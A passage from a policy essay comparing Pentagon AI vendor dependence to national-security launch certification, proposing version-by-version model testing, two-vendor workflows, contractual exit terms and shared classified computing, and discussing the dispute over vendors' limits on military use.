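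The department could reduce the reserve further by deciding in advance which work can wait, as the Space Force does with its less urgent satellites. If no more than half the work is urgent, two vendors need no spare computers, because either can do all the urgent work on the computers it already uses.

If the department pays for reserve computers, it should not repeat its mistake with ULA, which it paid for readiness in a lump sum that nobody could divide among missions. A vendor should report the cost of its reserve separately and prove from time to time that the reserve works.

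### The argument for copying launch

After the Anthropic dispute, Emil Michael promised that the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one model, as Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) reported. The simplest plan would be to approve several vendors, as the Air Force certified several launch providers. This would be enough if five premises held:

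1. Approving a second supplier opens competition.
2. Approved suppliers can replace one another.
3. An approval stays valid when the product changes.
4. Suppliers fail independently.
5. The market can support several suppliers.

Certification opened launches to competition, although ULA did not take part in the first contest. Approval alone did less to open competition in AI, because OpenAI's models were approved for the highest classification level while Claude was still the only frontier model in use on classified networks.

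One certified launch provider could replace another only where engineers had prepared for the switch, as they had for the GPS satellites. The replacement of Claude followed the same pattern. Maven switched early because Palantir controlled the connections.

AI has two advantages over launch. A new AI vendor doesn't need to build a factory or a launch pad before it can serve another customer, and two models can do the same job side by side, whereas a satellite launches only once. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that users who compare several models' answers learn sooner that the models differ and make mistakes, which may protect them from trusting any one too much.

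The invented intelligence unit receives 200 field reports a day and has two tuned models that each label 94 percent of them correctly. It could send every report to vendor A and also send 5 percent of them to vendor B. That would add 5 percent to the computing bill and give the unit 3,650 comparisons a year. With the overlap of errors assumed earlier, one model would be right and the other wrong on about 8 percent of the compared reports, so an analyst would have about six disagreements a week to settle. These comparisons would keep the unit informed of how well B was doing on the unit's own reports. They would miss most of the errors that both models made, and the unit would need reports with known answers to catch those.

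The assumption least likely to hold for AI is that a certification remains valid after the product changes. This was doubtful even for rockets, though engineers at least knew what had changed in the upgraded Falcon 9. When a vendor releases a new AI model, only tests can show which tasks it does worse than the old one.

In both markets, several suppliers can fail at once for the same reason. Besides the BE-4 engine, the Space Force's launch providers share facilities for preparing satellites. Astrotech, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary, prepares most national security satellites for launch, and GAO found that the Pentagon had limited capacity for this work. Certifying more rockets does not add to that capacity. Palantir occupies a similar position in Maven, and models from different companies tend to make some of the same mistakes.

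The customer can also rule out several vendors at once. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply chain law could cover any company that insists on limits the department dislikes, and CCIA has complained that this reading leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. A new administration could object to a condition three vendors share and lose all three.

Of the premises behind the launch arrangement, AI best fits the last, that commercial demand will help keep several providers in business. Boeing and Lockheed lost the commercial customers they had counted on, and the government ended up paying to keep one company going. SpaceX accounted for 95 percent of American launches in 2024, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Reigniting Rocket Competition* (2025), although this overstates its hold on the market because many of those launches carried its own Starlink satellites.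 AI vendors compete for a huge commercial market, so the Pentagon doesn't have to pay to keep a second one in business. But this weakens the Pentagon's bargaining position, because a vendor can more easily walk away from a customer that accounts for a small part of its sales.

### An approval that survives updates

One idea in the Air Force's guide fits AI better than the rest of the launch process does. Under the guide, certification checks the "non-recurring" part of launch preparation, meaning the work engineers do once, as the Department of Defense Inspector General explains. The certificate also marks the company as technically fit for future missions. A readiness review before each launch covers whatever varies.

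For AI, the model itself belongs with the things that vary. The department could approve the vendor, its hosting and its way of delivering updates, and treat each new version as a launch:

| | Approved once, then reviewed every year | Checked for every version |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Ownership, security of the weights, cleared staff, stated limits on use | Any change to those limits |
| Hosting | Authorization for each classification level, what it shares with other vendors' hosting | Computers needed per request |
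| Updates | Notice period, right to keep the old version, description of changes | Accuracy, format and refusals, with the safety filter switched on |

A failed test would then keep one version out of service without ending the vendor's approval. The Air Force followed the same principle when it kept SpaceX certified after the 2015 Falcon 9 accident. But a vendor that repeatedly delivered bad updates, or changed its filters without notice, would risk losing its approval.

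The second element is to build each important workflow on two vendors' models. A workflow is one job from start to finish, such as turning field reports into a sorted list, with its prompts, connections and tests. One vendor might do 80 percent of the work and the other 20. Dividing the requests does not itself double the computing bill, but building and testing the workflow for both models takes extra staff time. The vendors should also use different clouds, and if both reach users through the same integrator, the department should have the right to take its data, prompts and test results elsewhere.

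Staff then have to rehearse switching to the backup model. Suppose each update to that model or the software around it has a 15 percent chance of breaking the backup connection unnoticed. After four updates, the chance that the backup still works is 0.85 to the fourth power, or 52 percent. A unit that sent all its work through the backup for a day after each update would find the break while the main model was still available. Rehearsals would also reveal undocumented connections.

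The inequality for a second launch supplier, *p* × *q* × *L* > *P*, can help decide which AI workflows need a backup vendor. In an invented example, the backup costs $2 million a year and the chance of losing the main vendor is 10 percent a year. If the backup works 80 percent of the time, it pays for itself when the disruption would cost more than $25 million. If it works only 52 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about $38 million. A disruption to Maven would easily exceed either threshold. A disruption to a tool that drafts meeting notes wouldn't, because its users could open a different chatbot.

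The assessment team that Congress ordered should both run the tests and keep the questions, because those questions are the quickest way to judge a departing vendor's replacement.

Contracts should also cover how the relationship ends. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move off Claude if it wanted another vendor. A clause setting the length of the handover and the vendor's duties during it would have been more reliable for both sides than Amodei's goodwill or the department's six-month order.

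### Cost, delay and the incumbents' advantage

The department should require workflows to run on two models only for the few dozen jobs that an operation depends on. Offices with less critical work could use whatever they liked. Supporting a second model takes staff time, and a workflow that has to run on both can't make full use of a feature that only one of them has. Some offices will object that this is wasteful, which would be a fair criticism if the rule covered every use of AI. For the critical jobs, losing a feature is a reasonable tradeoff.

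Delay is a more serious problem, since Hegseth's strategy lists certification among the obstacles to remove. Under the scheme, the slow review happens before anyone is waiting for a particular model, and the repeated checks could take days rather than months. If one vendor's new version failed, users would still have the other vendor's latest model. However, the first approval would still be slow. ChatGPT and Grok each took seven months or more to reach GenAI.mil, and testing an agent that works for hours without supervision takes longer than testing a model's answers.

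The approval process could also protect companies that are already approved. In 2013, new launch companies told GAO that changing requirements could affect their designs and certification schedules. The Air Force also required them to launch from its own sites, which was reasonable because other sites lacked the equipment for military launches, but the rule still favored ULA. Similarly, requiring AI vendors to use an approved classified data center favors Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which own such centers.

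The department can reduce this advantage without lowering its standards. It could freeze the requirements for a vendor whose review has begun, let small companies seek approval for a single task, and pay for their testing, as it paid Impulse and Relativity $5 million each. But SpaceX has won the big orders in Lane 1 even though the lane has seven providers, so a fair approval process would probably still leave most of the AI work with three or four large vendors. That would be enough to let the department replace one of them.

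### Who may refuse a mission

No launch company appears to have turned down a satellite because of what it would do in orbit, so the launch program offers no direct guide to the dispute that removed Claude. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Thayer likewise argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Officials, unlike vendors, answer to the president and the public for the conduct of a war.

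This argument is strongest when there is only one vendor. If Claude is the only model in Maven and its maker objects to a use, the commander has no other model to use, whereas a tested alternative that was already connected would limit the delay to a few seconds. A department that really had several interchangeable vendors would therefore have much less need to demand "any lawful use" from all of them or to punish one that refused.

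Others worry that competition removes a check on how the Pentagon uses AI, because a vendor's refusal matters less when a rival will accept, and every vendor knows it can be replaced. Toh and Mullins observe that the agreements the Pentagon made after the dispute appear to give it more control over how it uses the models. Supporters of this check included former service secretaries, retired senior officers and employees of OpenAI and Google, who filed or sought to file briefs for Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Thayer's institute filed the only outside brief for the government.

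Vendors' limits were a weak check to begin with, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or stop it. An article in Lawfare argues more broadly that agreements with individual vendors bind only the parties that signed them, and that enforcement depends on the technical controls a vendor can maintain inside someone else's system. It concludes that such agreements are a bad way to govern domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That seems right whether one trusts the Pentagon or Anthropic more. Important limits should be in a statute, where they would apply to every vendor and remain in force if the military changed suppliers. Until Congress writes one, though, removing vendors' limits leaves the public with less protection than it had.

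In a two-vendor workflow, software could send any request that one model refuses straight to the other, without a person deciding whether it should. The department could have the software record each such case and send the record to a military lawyer. Most would be harmless, such as a model refusing to process a document because it mentions explosives. But a pattern of refusals involving surveillance of Americans would be worth knowing about, even if the second model had completed the requests.

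Launch buying also suggests a way to keep vendors that limit how their AI is used. Lane 1 is open to companies that can meet only some of the requirements, while Lane 2 requires all of them. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause applies the Lane 2 rule to every AI purchase, including software for travel claims. The department could require the clause only for targeting and similar work, and let vendors with published limits do the rest. It would still have to watch for other work that gradually becomes targeting or something similar, which is easier to do with paperwork than inside Maven.

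### Other ways to reduce dependence

No one appears to have proposed certifying AI vendors on the launch model. SatNews' editorial *The Pentagon’s Faustian Bargain* (2025) comes closest to connecting the two markets. Written when the Pentagon announced that it would add Grok, it warns that Elon Musk's rockets, satellites and AI together create a single point of failure, but it does not compare how the government approves them. Published proposals for reducing dependence on AI vendors recommend other measures.

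The military could run models whose weights it holds. Robert Dees, a retired general, argued in Fortune (2026) that speed and capability matter in military AI but control matters most. The department has begun to act on a similar idea, and Michael described including open-source vendors among the eight companies as a new effort. An open-weight model is usually weaker than the best commercial ones, so it makes most sense as a third choice behind two of them, in case both vendors leave or the department bans them.

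Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, wants policymakers to keep the whole commercial AI market diverse and open to challengers. This would help the Pentagon, which can only choose among the companies that exist, but a second model would still have to be connected to Maven.

Toh and Mullins accept that rebuilding the government's own capacity would bring inefficiency and upfront costs, and they don't ask the government to stop buying commercial technology. Keeping its own test questions, prompts and labeled reports would be a start, and would make every other part of the two-vendor scheme easier.

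Launch offers a precedent for the government providing infrastructure to private vendors. SpaceX and ULA own their rockets but fly them mostly from federal bases, where the government provides radar, tracking, roads and security. While a company develops its launch program, the Space Force licenses it land for a pad for five years at a time, and can end the license if the company makes too little progress. GAO reports that the Pentagon expects to spend about $17 billion on launch services over five years and nearly $1.4 billion on this infrastructure.

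A government-owned classified computing center could work the same way. Any approved vendor could install its model there, so newcomers would not need their own data centers. Computers that one vendor stopped using could run another's model, which would remove much of the need for a separate reserve of computers. Vendors would resist parts of this. OpenAI wants its models to run only in the cloud behind its own filters, Google designs Gemini around its own chips, and every developer worries about theft of its weights.

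A shared facility can also fall behind demand, as the federal launch bases have. Commercial launches from these bases have more than quadrupled since 2021. GAO found that the Pentagon lacked the schedules it needed to fit in its own satellites and struggled to bill companies correctly for its help. A shared computing center would need firm rules about whose work goes first and enough money to expand before it filled up.
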